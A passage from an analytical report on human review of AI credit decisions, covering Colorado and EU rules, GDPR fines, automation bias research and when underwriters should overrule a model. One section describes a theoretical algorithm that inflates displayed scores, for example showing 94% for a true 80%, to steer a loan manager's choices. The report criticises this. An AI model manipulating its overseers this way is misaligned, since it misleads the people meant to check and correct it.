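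Colorado law defines that review more precisely than EU law does. The reviewer must have training, the authority to change the decision, and enough information to understand the system's limitations and the main factors behind its output. The reviewer must also consider the available relevant primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". But the lender must provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the law does not define. A lender might argue that an hour's review of a $300 loan is not commercially reasonable because it would cost more than the loan would earn.

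The state attorney general's detailed rules, still an interim draft in late October, presume that a system's output about an applicant influenced the decision if the underwriter saw it and reached the same result. The lender can rebut this, for instance by showing that the underwriter independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful underwriter will often agree with an accurate system. That is true, but the presumption still seems reasonable, because the lender knows what its underwriter did and the applicant does not, and a lender wrongly covered by the rules only has to provide some notices and reviews.

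Enforcement may be lenient at first. Applicants cannot sue under the law, and the attorney general must usually give a lender 60 days to fix a violation. Crenshaw reports that the attorney general's office plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt.

California's new rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan explains that businesses must let people opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The rules will probably affect few loans, because they apply only if no human was meaningfully involved, and because California's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law covers.

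### A review that could change the result

Suppose Anna Schmidt applies for the €12,000 car loan and scores 470, below the lender's threshold of 540 for automatic refusal. Her credit report lists a €9,400 loan that is three months in arrears. That loan belongs to another Anna Schmidt in the same town, and the credit bureau put it in the wrong file. Without that loan on her report, she would have scored 655, enough for automatic approval.

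A refusal letter that says only "you did not meet our lending criteria" would give an applicant nothing to check. A useful letter might tell her that the main reason was a €9,400 loan in arrears, name the bureau that reported it, and say that the lender would have approved her without it. It would also list the income, debts and employment details the system used, because the error may be in one of those instead.

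She now needs a quick way to correct the record. The lender could send her to the bureau, but the GDPR gives the bureau a month to answer, and longer for complex requests, and someone else may buy the car in that time. The lender would do better to accept her evidence directly. If the entry gives the borrower's year of birth as 1961 and her identity card shows 1990, an underwriter can settle the question in minutes. The bureau still has to correct its file, or the next lender will refuse her too.

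The reviewer must be able to disregard the bureau's entry and grant the loan. It is less clear how independent the reviewer has to be. Colorado's August draft called for an independent reviewer where feasible, according to the law firm Seyfarth. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for the US securities industry, argued that competence and authority matter, "not organizational separation".

SIFMA is probably right about wrong records, since any competent underwriter with enough authority could correct this one. The reviewer's independence matters more if the applicant objects to the rule itself. If the lender had marked Schmidt down for moving house recently and she had moved for a better job, the manager who wrote that rule would be a poor judge of her complaint. A small lender may have no separate review department, but it can at least choose a reviewer who neither wrote the rule nor made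 the first decision.

The reviewer then has to judge the case afresh. Running the system again on the same data will return the same score of 470, so they should first establish the correct facts, then get a new score and read the rest of the file. They might still refuse her for another reason, for example if her job ends next month and she has no other income. They also have good reason to check her evidence before approving the loan. Under Article 18, a lender cannot later cancel a loan or worsen its terms because it assessed the borrower incorrectly, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information.

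The reply should tell Schmidt which evidence the reviewer accepted and what the lender now offers. Any offer should be on the terms she would have had originally. If the lender still refuses, the reply should give the reviewer's own reasons instead of repeating the first letter. Article 18 sets no deadline, but the lender should try to answer while she can still buy the car.

The last step is to check whether the same fault affected other applicants. Suppose the bureau had matched people by name and postcode but not by date of birth. The lender could search its recent refusals for reports that list a loan under a date of birth other than the applicant's, and might find 14 more applicants like Schmidt. It should reopen those cases without waiting for complaints, and add a rule that sends any future mismatch of this kind to an underwriter.

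### Fines for unexplained refusals

German regulators have fined at least two financial companies that automatically refused credit card applications and then failed to explain why. In May 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000. The bank is listed as Deutsche Kreditbank in the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines. Its system had refused a customer with a good credit history and a high income. When he asked why, the bank gave him only general information about its scoring procedure, according to *Bank must pay fine due to GDPR violation*, by the law firm MTR Legal. He could not tell which facts had counted against him, so he complained to the authority.

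In a similar case in Hamburg, a financial company's system refused several customers despite their good creditworthiness, according to *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), an interim report by the city's data protection authority, HmbBfDI. The company did not adequately answer the customers' requests for reasons, and the legal blog datenschutz notizen describes its replies as boilerplate. The authority fined the company €492,000, after reducing the amount considerably because the company cooperated and worked to improve its process. The company accepted the fine.

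Both fines were for poor explanations, so they give lenders a reason to write better letters but don't directly require better decisions. A lender could explain a refusal perfectly and still have nobody willing to change it. A fine also doesn't get the applicant the credit card they were refused. The amounts are small for a large bank, although the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

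Regulators can also challenge the automation itself. The news site PPC Land reports that the Austrian authorities found automated scoring by the credit bureau KSV1870 unlawful because none of the GDPR's exceptions applied. But they accepted that Unsere Wasserkraft, an energy supplier, needed automated checks for its contracts, after it showed that checking its 6,000 to 10,000 monthly applications by hand would take about 18 full-time employees. The supplier's customers are now protected mainly by their right to contest a result afterwards.

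### What reviews on request miss

There appear to be no published figures on how many refused loan applicants ask for a human review or how many of them succeed. Without such figures, nobody can say how much these rights achieve in practice. Even reliable figures would be hard to interpret, because the people who ask for a review are not a random sample of those refused.

Reviewing refusals only when applicants ask can leave most wrong refusals in place. Suppose a lender refuses 2,000 people a month, 100 of them because of a wrong record. If 3% of the correctly assessed applicants ask for a review, and those with a wrong record are five times as likely to ask, the lender receives 72 requests, 57 from people it assessed correctly and 15 from people with a wrong record. Even if the reviewers make no mistakes, 85 of the 100 wrong refusals stand because those applicants didn't ask for a review.

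The lender would also overestimate its error rate if it relied on these reviews, because about 21% of them succeed, although only 5% of the refusals were wrong. Reviews on request therefore can't replace random file checks, but they are still worth doing because they correct mistakes for people who are waiting for an answer.

Some errors are almost impossible for an applicant to notice. Someone whose refusal letter mentions only a low score cannot know that the software misread a payslip. Discrimination is even harder to notice, because it shows up in comparisons between applicants and each person knows only their own result. *AI systems and a risk of discrimination in creditworthiness assessments* (Kalus, 2025) cites legal scholars' concern that AI systems are so complex and opaque that people may not recognise when the systems discriminate against them.

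Reviewers are even less likely to see wrong approvals, because applicants rarely contest a loan they wanted. When Commonwealth Bank's calculator left out customers' housing costs, the people it wrongly approved had no refusal to contest and might have discovered the mistake only when they could not repay.

Lenders can reduce unnoticed errors by showing every refused applicant the main facts the system used. If all 2,000 refusal letters in the example listed the applicant's income, debts and employment, many of the 100 people with a wrong record could find the mistake themselves. This would cost the lender very little, since it already has the data and has to send the letters.

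## Why underwriters follow wrong AI advice and what reduces it

When a system only advises, the underwriter is often the last person who can catch its mistake before the applicant gets an answer. An underwriter with the time and authority to reject a wrong recommendation may still accept it. According to the research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), automation bias leads people to act on bad advice and to miss problems the system did not flag. For example, an underwriter might follow a recommendation to refuse an applicant even though the payslip in the file shows a higher income than the system used. Or they might approve a loan without noticing that the applicant's job ends next month, because the system didn't flag it.

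People can also trust a system too little. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines overreliance as the share of a system's wrong recommendations that a person follows, and underreliance as the share of its correct ones that the person rejects. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and an underwriter follows 81 of the 90 correct ones and eight of the ten wrong ones. Overreliance is 80% and underreliance is 10%. If the underwriter became more suspicious and followed only half of each group, they would catch three more errors but reject 36 more correct recommendations. A remedy for automation bias therefore has to help people reject wrong recommendations without making them reject many more correct ones.

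### Anchoring on the score

An underwriter who sees a score before forming a view may start from that number and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, measured how far advice moves people:

influence = (final estimate − estimate without advice) / (system's estimate − estimate without advice)

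If an underwriter would have put the risk of default at 10% but settles on 20% after seeing the system's estimate of 30%, the influence is 0.5. Moving halfway is reasonable if the system's estimate reflects something the underwriter missed. But if the estimate is too high because another person's debt was wrongly listed on the credit report, the underwriter's estimate now includes half of that error.

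The evidence that anchoring matters in lending is weaker than one might expect. Green and Chen tried entering the system's estimate as the default answer, which should strengthen anchoring, but people were about as accurate as when they only saw the estimate on the screen. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) varied whether US loan professionals saw the AI's output or the application first, and found no systematic difference in their decisions. The output came first in only 10% of cases, though, so the study could have missed a small effect.

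### Less checking when errors are rare

People who receive automated advice tend to skip their own checks. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), found this in aviation, medicine and the military, and attributed it to limited attention. An underwriter who has a recommendation has less reason to open the payslips, and may spend the time on a file without one. Language-model summaries could make this worse. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work in which fluent AI help left people feeling that they understood a lot when they had learned the least.

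Skipping checks can also seem sensible when errors are rare. Suppose the system uses a wrong fact in 1% of files, and comparing the facts with the documents takes five minutes per file. An underwriter then has to check 100 files on average to find one error, which takes more than eight hours. If the provider reduces the error rate to 0.2%, finding one takes about 42 hours. Underwriters may therefore stop looking for errors as the system improves, even though some remain.

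Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which people have less reason to make an effort as the AI gets better, so a better AI can lead to worse results from the person and the AI together. Dell'Acqua tested the model on 181 professional recruiters who reviewed 44 CVs. Those with the better AI spent less time on the CVs and judged them less accurately.

### Time pressure and extra effort

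Parasuraman and Manzey found that people skip checks more often when they have a lot to think about at once. An underwriter with 60 files waiting and a manager asking about the queue is in that position.

Even a little extra work can discourage people from correcting AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested data labels. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. The task was not lending, but underwriters face the same imbalance if they must write a justification only when they reject a recommendation. A lender could easily fix this by asking for a short reason whether they accept or reject it.

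### Fear of blame

If an underwriter approves an applicant the system recommended refusing and the borrower defaults, the records show who overrode the system. But nobody finds out about the mistake when an underwriter follows the system and refuses someone who would have repaid. An underwriter who worries about blame therefore has a reason to let wrong refusals stand.

Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, suggest a similar explanation for what they saw at a Colombian bank. Credit committee members may hesitate to rely on evidence that others cannot verify, even when it points to the right decision, because a bad outcome would damage their reputation. A score makes such a decision easier to defend. Green and Chen cite earlier work on a related effect, in which an automated system acts as a "moral buffer" that makes people feel less responsible for what they do.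 Neither study measured whether underwriters fear being blamed for overriding AI, so this explanation is plausible but has little direct evidence.

### Distrust after a visible mistake

People can also stop using a good system because they saw it make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this tendency algorithm aversion in a 2014 paper, and Green and Chen cite evidence that people tolerate fewer errors from algorithms than from other people. An underwriter who sees the system misjudge one freelancer might also start to ignore its scores for teachers and nurses, which may be very accurate.

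In 2018 the same three researchers reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. Letting underwriters move a score by a few points might persuade sceptics to use a lender's system, but it would do little for an applicant whose score is 185 points too low because of somebody else's debt.

### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest experiment with European lending staff to test whether people correct an AI that discriminates. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023, about half from banking and half from human resources.

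The researchers first created loan applicants whose behaviour they could observe. They gave each of 528 members of the public 100 units of experimental money, which an investment turned into 300. Each person then chose how much to return to the lender, and the average was 108. Each banker later saw 12 pairs of these applicants, with each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and chose one from each pair to lend to. The bankers earned real money based on how much one of their chosen applicants had returned.

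About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat. The rest had a "fair" AI that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen also marked each characteristic with plus or minus signs to explain the system's overall grade.

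Participants barely followed either system. Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one.

The advice still changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they slightly favoured women as a whole group. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians. Bankers who worked alone showed no significant preference by gender or nationality. The table shows how much the applicants repaid on loans of 100 units.

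| | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants the bankers chose | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Applicants the AI recommended | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |

The bankers did about as well as chance, with or without AI. In a shorter paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the researchers concluded that they had found algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The bankers rejected much of the AI's advice but failed to single out the bad advice. A lender whose underwriters overrode the AI this often might think its oversight was working very well, even though the underwriters would be losing it money and still letting some of the discrimination through.

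The warning about discrimination seems to have had no effect, which casts doubt on the AI Act's requirement that people be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. How much the professionals said they relied on the AI was also unrelated to how much they actually did, so a lender cannot use a staff survey to find out whether its underwriters follow the system too readily.

In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they were reluctant to challenge company guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. These answers suggest that underwriters probably won't object if their bank's guidelines produce a discriminatory result.

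The experiment differs from real lending, which limits what a bank can conclude from it. Returning money in a game shows honesty or generosity more than the ability to repay a loan. The bankers had six facts about each applicant and no documents to check, so the experiment tested whether they would resist a known bias, but not whether they would notice errors such as a misread payslip. The researchers also trained the AI on the same 528 people it assessed, so its advantage over the bankers may be smaller than the table shows.

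### Whether people notice bad advice

Green and Chen had earlier tested whether people rely on an algorithm more when its advice is good. In March 2019 they recruited 732 members of the public through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant estimated the risk of default on 40 real loans from the US online lender Lending Club. The algorithm used the same seven facts that participants saw, such as income, credit score and interest rate.

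The researchers scored each estimate as 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. Someone who estimates a 20% risk scores 0.96 if the borrower repays and 0.36 if the borrower defaults. People without advice averaged 0.757, people who saw the algorithm's estimate averaged 0.802, and the algorithm alone averaged 0.823. The advice made people more accurate, but they would have scored higher by copying it every time.

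Participants also could not tell when the advice was good. In four of the five ways of presenting the advice, they relied on the algorithm just as much when its estimate was poor as when it was accurate. More confident participants were not more accurate, and under two of the presentations they were less accurate. The participants were not loan officers, so professionals might do better. However, Walter (2023) reports a similar result from a 2022 experiment by Biermann and colleagues, whose participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations.

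Seeing a risk score may also make people more cautious. Chen's NeurIPS talk, *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, described further experiments with Green in which algorithmic risk assessments increased participants' risk aversion. In lending, that could lead underwriters to wrongly refuse more loans even if the score is correct.

These results make accuracy a slightly misleading measure of oversight. In Green and Chen's experiment, participants generally did better the more often they matched the algorithm, because it was more accurate than they were. A remedy can therefore raise average accuracy just by getting people to agree with the algorithm more often, without making them better at catching its mistakes.

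### An algorithm that learns its user's habits

If people misjudge advice in predictable ways, a provider could design the advice to compensate for their errors. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, worked out mathematically how far an algorithm designed this way could control a loan manager's decisions.

Their example is a manager who underestimates high probabilities of repayment and so lends too cautiously. If the system shows a probability *n*, the manager acts as though it were

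*n*^γ / (*n*^γ + (1 − *n*)^γ),

where γ describes how strongly the manager distorts probabilities. A γ of 1 means no distortion. For this manager γ is 0.5, which has the effect of taking the square root of the odds. An 80% chance of repayment is odds of 4 to 1. The manager treats these as 2 to 1, or 67%, and may refuse a good applicant. To make the manager act on odds of 4 to 1, the system has to show 16 to 1, which is 94%.

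The algorithm can learn γ from the manager's past decisions, even if it showed unadjusted scores at the time. In another example from the paper, a manager is too lenient towards applicants of their own racial group, and the algorithm lowers those applicants' scores to offset the favouritism. A real lender that did this would be adjusting scores by race, which would be hard to defend.

Xu and Dean assume that the algorithm knows the ideal decision exactly and that the manager has no information of their own. If both were true, the lender would not need the manager. In practice, the manager may know that the system has the wrong income for an applicant, and an exaggerated score makes that knowledge less likely to change the result. The manager could still override the system, but would be deciding based on a false number. The AI Act requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly,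 which they cannot do if the system displays 94% when the true figure is 80%.

The steering also works less well once the manager notices it. Xu and Dean show that a manager who expects manipulation will trust only rough information, such as a range for the right figure. The paper is purely theoretical, but a provider could steer managers unintentionally, for instance by training its system to maximise the quality of final decisions instead of the accuracy of its scores.

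### Recording a judgment before seeing the score

If seeing a score discourages underwriters from thinking independently, lenders can hide it until the underwriter has recorded a view. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among "cognitive forcing functions", which are prompts that make people think before they can accept advice. It reports that such prompts reduce overreliance.

Green and Chen's participants did best when they made their own estimate first and revised it after seeing the algorithm's. They averaged 0.813, compared with 0.802 for those who saw the algorithm's estimate straight away. Estimating first closed 82% of the gap between unaided people and the algorithm, while seeing the algorithm's estimate straight away closed 68%. Even their first estimates, at 0.799, were much better than those of people who never saw the algorithm, apparently because they learned from its answers on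 earlier loans. But participants who estimated first were no better at telling good advice from bad. Those who saw the algorithm perform worse tended to rate it as more accurate.

Professionals may gain less from making an early estimate. Dreyfuss and Hoong asked loan specialists for an estimate before showing them the second piece of information in most cases, and only at the end in the rest. The early estimate made no systematic difference to the specialists' decisions.

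Paravisini and Schoar tested the idea at BancaMia, a bank that lends to very small businesses in Colombia. Its average loan was below $1,300 at the time. Loan officers there visit applicants, estimate their sales and costs, and take each application to a committee that includes the branch manager. During a four-month trial in eight branches, the researchers randomly assigned applications to three groups. Committees decided on the first group without seeing a credit score. For the second, they saw the score from the start. For the third, they recorded a decision before seeing the score, knowing they would see it immediately afterwards.

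Without a score, committees sometimes failed to decide, and passed the case to a regional manager or sent the officer back for more information. Having a score cut these non-decisions by more than 40%. One group of committees decided before seeing the score, and three-quarters of the improvement in that group came at that stage. They had the same information as before, so the researchers concluded that knowing a score was coming had made them work harder.

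Committees that decided before seeing the score almost never changed their decision afterward. This suggests that recording a judgment first can protect people from a misleading score, but it may also make them ignore a useful one. The trial cannot show which effect occurred, because the score was calculated from facts the committees already had and nobody planted errors in it. Deciding first did no visible harm here, since loan sizes and default rates were about the same as when committees saw the score from the start.

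The scores led committees to spend more time on applications, mainly the difficult ones, but saved the bank regional managers' time and second meetings. An underwriter working alone would not save the bank any meetings. If recording a first judgment takes two minutes, doing so for 500 referred files a month adds about 17 hours of work. That seems worthwhile when the underwriter has documents to judge. If they have only the few numbers the model used, a first judgment is unlikely to reveal much.

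### Explanations

Explanations meant to help underwriters spot an AI's mistakes can make wrong advice more convincing. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether these were right or wrong. People were no more accurate with explanations than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

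Green and Chen also found that listing the factors that raised or lowered the estimated risk did not significantly improve accuracy. However, these explanations were the only presentation in the loan task that led people to rely on the algorithm more when it was more accurate. The same kind of explanation had the opposite effect in a parallel task about releasing defendants before trial, so the loan result may have been due to chance.

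Longer, more fluent explanations from a language model do not necessarily help either. *From Text to Trust* added a language model's analysis to an AI's recommendations, presented either all at once or step by step. Neither version significantly changed people's accuracy, overreliance or underreliance.

The results are better among professional loan evaluators. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) ran a field experiment in which some evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. Lu explained in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that seeing these factors made evaluators' overrides more selective but not much more frequent. They became better at noticing when the algorithm's reasons contradicted each other. A lender might see this when the system recommends refusal although nearly every factor shown favours the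 applicant. The evaluators' corrections reduced wrong refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals.

Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, ran another field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators made better decisions, with less gender bias, when they had both the algorithm's explanations and a lot of information about the applicant. This may be why explanations didn't help the Joint Research Centre's bankers, who had only six facts to compare them with.

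*Trusting the Tool* points to research that could reconcile these findings. Explanations reduce overreliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than working it out. An underwriter can check "Monthly income €2,090, from the March payslip" in a few seconds if a picture of the payslip is next to it. "Short credit history lowered the score" may be true, but the underwriter cannot tell from it whether the score is right. Lenders should therefore ask providers for explanations that show the facts the system used and where each came from, before asking for a more detailed account of the model. Such explanations take little time to check and help with the kind of error a person can correct.

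### Showing uncertainty

A probability gives the underwriter more information than a plain "approve" or "refuse", so it ought to help them judge when to follow the advice. Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this in October and November 2024 on 149 US loan officers, underwriters and processors with an average of 12 years' experience. Each made ten practice decisions and then 50 more on simplified versions of real applications. They earned a bonus for approving applicants who had repaid on time and for refusing those who had not.

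Depending on the round, specialists saw no AI output, the AI's estimated probability of repayment, or only whether that probability was above a set threshold.

| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| The application only | 68% |
| The application and the probability | 70% |
| The application and whether it was above 30% | 69% |
| The application and whether it was above 50% | 74% |
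| The application and whether it was above 70% | 67% |

Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, compared with 82% for following the AI every time. Seeing the AI's exact probability did not improve decisions by a statistically significant amount over seeing the application alone. Seeing a simple yes or no did, but only when the threshold was set correctly. It was also about 7% faster than seeing the probability, at 43 seconds per application.

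The right threshold was 50% only because the bonus was the same for correct approvals and correct refusals. In the earlier car-loan example, where a default costs far more than a good loan earns, the threshold would be about 87%.

This remedy makes people follow a good system more closely, but that doesn't mean they catch its errors. The AI in the experiment had all the information the specialists had, so they had no independent evidence to correct it with. Real underwriters sometimes have such evidence. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that loan officers at a small-business lender added more profit beyond the AI's advice when decisions drew on information that is hard to put into numbers. If the AI has misread an income, a "no" by itself gives the underwriter even less information than a probability would. A lender could show the yes or no together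 with the income and debts it was based on, although Dreyfuss and Hoong did not test that combination.

A probability of repayment also does not show how uncertain the estimate is. A model can estimate a 92% chance of repayment with little apparent uncertainty even when it has used the wrong person's credit report. An underwriter shown a range, such as 60% to 95%, might realize that the model's training data included few similar applicants, but would not learn that the credit report belonged to someone else. Dreyfuss and Hoong did not test ranges, but their results suggest that underwriters might find a range even harder to use than a single number.

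### Practice on known errors

Just showing people how cases turned out can make their predictions worse, which matters because lenders often respond to poor oversight with training. When Green and Chen told participants after each estimate whether the borrower had defaulted, the participants scored 0.779 on average, compared with 0.802 for people who received the same advice without feedback. Many who got feedback started predicting a risk of 0% or 100%, as if they should have known each outcome in advance.

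Experience with bad advice may not help much either. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Dreyfuss and Hoong reviewed research on training people out of biased reasoning and concluded that such training mostly fails unless it is very extensive, and that any benefit rarely carries over to other subjects.

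Underwriters can still practise on errors that have a clear answer, such as a system using €2,090 when the payslip shows €2,900. A default does not prove that a 20% risk estimate was wrong, so an underwriter can easily learn the wrong lesson from it. Practice on 20 files with clear errors, at ten minutes each, would take a little over three hours and would at least teach underwriters where to look. There appears to be no published trial of this with underwriters, so a lender that tries it should measure whether they catch more errors afterwards.

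### Lighter caseloads

Giving underwriters fewer files should help if they skip checks because they are busy. The evidence for this comes mainly from research on attention in other professions, and no experiment appears to have reduced underwriters' caseloads and counted the errors they caught.

Giving underwriters more time is also the most expensive remedy. A lender that refers 500 files a month and allows 30 minutes for each instead of 20 needs 250 hours of underwriters' time instead of 167, a difference of more than half a full-time job. The extra time may achieve little if underwriters have stopped expecting to find errors, because they could spend it rereading the same score and summary. A lender with a limited budget would probably do better to keep 20 minutes for most files and allow more when the system's facts conflict with the documents or the underwriter's first judgment differs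 from the recommendation.

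## When underwriters should overrule the AI

A good system is right most of the time, so underwriters have far more chances to overrule a correct result than to fix a wrong one. Whether their overrides do more good than harm depends mostly on what they know that the model doesn't, and partly on how the lender pays them.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose the system gets a share *e* of cases wrong. Reviewers correct a share *s* of its errors but also spoil a share *f* of its correct results. The errors left after the review are those the reviewers missed and those they introduced:

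final error rate = *e*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review helps only if this is below *e*. Subtracting *e*(1 − *s*) from both sides gives the condition

*es* > (1 − *e*)*f*,

which means that reviewers must correct more cases than they spoil. The formula works for any definition of an error, provided that the lender uses the same one before and after the review.

If an AI system gets 5% of 10,000 loan applications wrong, it makes 500 errors. Reviewers who catch 40% of them correct 200 and leave 300. If the reviewers also wrongly overrule 3% of the 9,500 correct results, they add 285 errors, bringing the total to 585, which is more than without review. If they wrongly overrule only 1%, they add 95 and the total falls to 395. At this 40% catch rate, review reduces total errors only if reviewers wrongly overrule less than about 2.1% of the correct results.

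Review helps if more than half of all overrides are right. The reviewers who wrongly overturn 3% of the correct results overrule the system 485 times and are right 200 times, or 41% of the time. Those who wrongly overturn 1% overrule it 295 times and are right 68% of the time. An underwriter should therefore overrule the system only if the system is probably wrong about the applicant. A vague doubt is rarely enough to show that when 95% of the results are correct.

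The two shares are closely related to overreliance and underreliance. The underwriter in the earlier example followed 81 of 90 correct recommendations and eight of ten wrong ones, correcting two of the system's errors but adding nine new ones. The number of errors rose from ten to 17, even though the underwriter followed the system 89% of the time.

Improving the system makes it harder for reviewers to help. If reviewers catch 40% of errors and spoil 1% of correct results, then in 10,000 decisions they fix 200 and spoil 95 when the system's error rate is 5%. When the error rate falls to 1%, they fix 40 and spoil 99, which makes the results worse overall. A lender that upgrades its model should therefore check again whether its reviewers help.

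Overrides are more likely to help if the lender chooses which files underwriters see. Suppose the system's facts conflict with the documents in 500 of the 10,000 files, and 200 of those 500 results are wrong. If underwriters correct 70% of these errors and wrongly change 5% of the correct results, they fix 140 results and spoil 15. The other 9,500 files contain 300 errors that are harder to see. If underwriters correct 30% of those and wrongly change 2% of the correct results, they fix 90 and spoil 184. The lender would do better to send underwriters only a random sample of those files, to look for unknown faults.

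The formula counts all errors equally, but some cost the lender more than others. In the car-loan example, a repaid loan earns €900 and a default costs €6,000. An underwriter who approves applicants the AI refused breaks even only if about 87% of them repay, while one who refuses applicants the AI approved breaks even if just 13% of them would have defaulted. A lender that considers only its profit will let underwriters overrule the AI freely to refuse loans but rarely to approve them, and applicants will bear most of the harm.

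### When people have little to add

Much of the early research suggested that adding a person to a good AI system makes its decisions worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in tasks where people had to make a decision. The combination tended to outperform both when the person alone was more accurate than the AI. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, and most had nothing to do with lending.

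Later evidence from a bank is more encouraging. In a study with a large European savings bank, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) compared investment advice from AI alone with advice from AI and a human banker. Giving the banker the final say did not make the advice worse, and customers were more likely to follow it. But investment advice is quite different from a loan decision, and avoiding worse advice is a modest result if the aim is to correct errors.

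In the largest randomised comparison in lending, automated underwriting did better than human underwriters. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) studied one of the ten largest US car lenders, which introduced automated underwriting in 2013 while keeping its human underwriters. The lender randomly assigned each application to one or the other. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to some 140,000 loans.

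The machine's loans earned a profit of about 29.1%, compared with 26.4% for the human underwriters' loans. The default rate on the machine's loans was 1.6 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 6.8%. But the machine charged 0.44 percentage points more interest, so part of the extra profit came from borrowers paying more rather than from correcting errors. The results cover only loans that the lender made, so they don't show whether people or the machine wrongly refused more applicants.

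According to the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, people and the machine performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, people did much worse, while the machine's performance stayed fairly stable. This raises doubts about automating the easy cases and referring the hard ones to people. If a case is hard because the outcome is close to a coin toss, a person will probably do no better than the model. People are more likely to help when the model lacks a fact that they can find out.

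### When people know something the model doesn't

An experiment in *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) shows how valuable such knowledge can be. It involved 428 lenders, all companies that sell goods to other firms on credit. They used a scoring platform whose neural network predicted whether each customer would pay on time and recommended a credit limit. At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave a random half of the lenders a slider to raise or lower that limit and told them to use it for their "expertise and private information". The other half saw only the recommendation, though many of them could still depart from it to some extent.

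Lenders with the slider deviated from the recommendations 18% more than the control group did. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and did not lend more in total. Over the next two months, the share of credit that their customers failed to pay on time fell by 13% more than the control group's.

The gain came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts. For listed companies, and for private ones with accounts, the model did just as well without the extra discretion. The researchers think the model already reflected the public information, while suppliers knew things about obscure customers that were not in any database. In one note on the platform, for example, a customer promised to pay eventually because the supplier had offered generous terms from the start.

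*Technology is changing lending*, a published discussion of the experiment, questions this explanation because Costello and colleagues found larger adjustments for newer customers, whom lenders had had less time to get to know. The slider may simply have drawn lenders' attention to the credit limit. The researchers attribute the larger adjustments to the fact that lenders investigate new customers most thoroughly, while the model has little payment history for them. The platform did not save the slider movements, so the researchers had to infer them from the amounts lent.

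Some of the adjustments also had little to do with risk. In the 2019 draft, lenders with the slider did worse on late payments from customers that several suppliers were competing for, but their total sales orders grew much faster. They may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. The 2020 version, by Costello and colleagues, reports stronger effects from the slider in competitive markets, but that statement doesn't separate risk from sales. A bank that lends to consumers has no goods to sell them, so it would not get the same benefit.

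According to *The value of Man in AI and Man*, people made the lending decisions at a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, from 2016 to 2020. AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and since then loan officers have made them with the AI's recommendations. Chen and colleagues found that these officers added more profit when they used information that is hard to quantify, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. *AI-assisted Lending*, a discussant's slides on the study, lists examples of such information from the officers' written comments, including family support, business prospects, and explanations for a lawsuit or a gap in cash flow.

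Extra information helps only if people know where to apply it. In Lu and Zhang's study, microloan evaluators did better when they had both rich information and the machine's explanations, but they added nothing to the final results when they had only one of the two.

Liu found a similar division of labour in more than 30,000 loans from another Chinese small-business lender. A machine-learning model was much better than loan officers at using the recorded figures. But officers took striking figures, such as a sudden jump in cash flow, as a cue to telephone and find out more, which the model could not do.

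These studies disagree less than they seem to once they are sorted by what the people knew.

| Study | What people knew that the model didn't | How they did |
|---|---|---|
| Dreyfuss and Hoong | Nothing | Less accurate than the AI alone |
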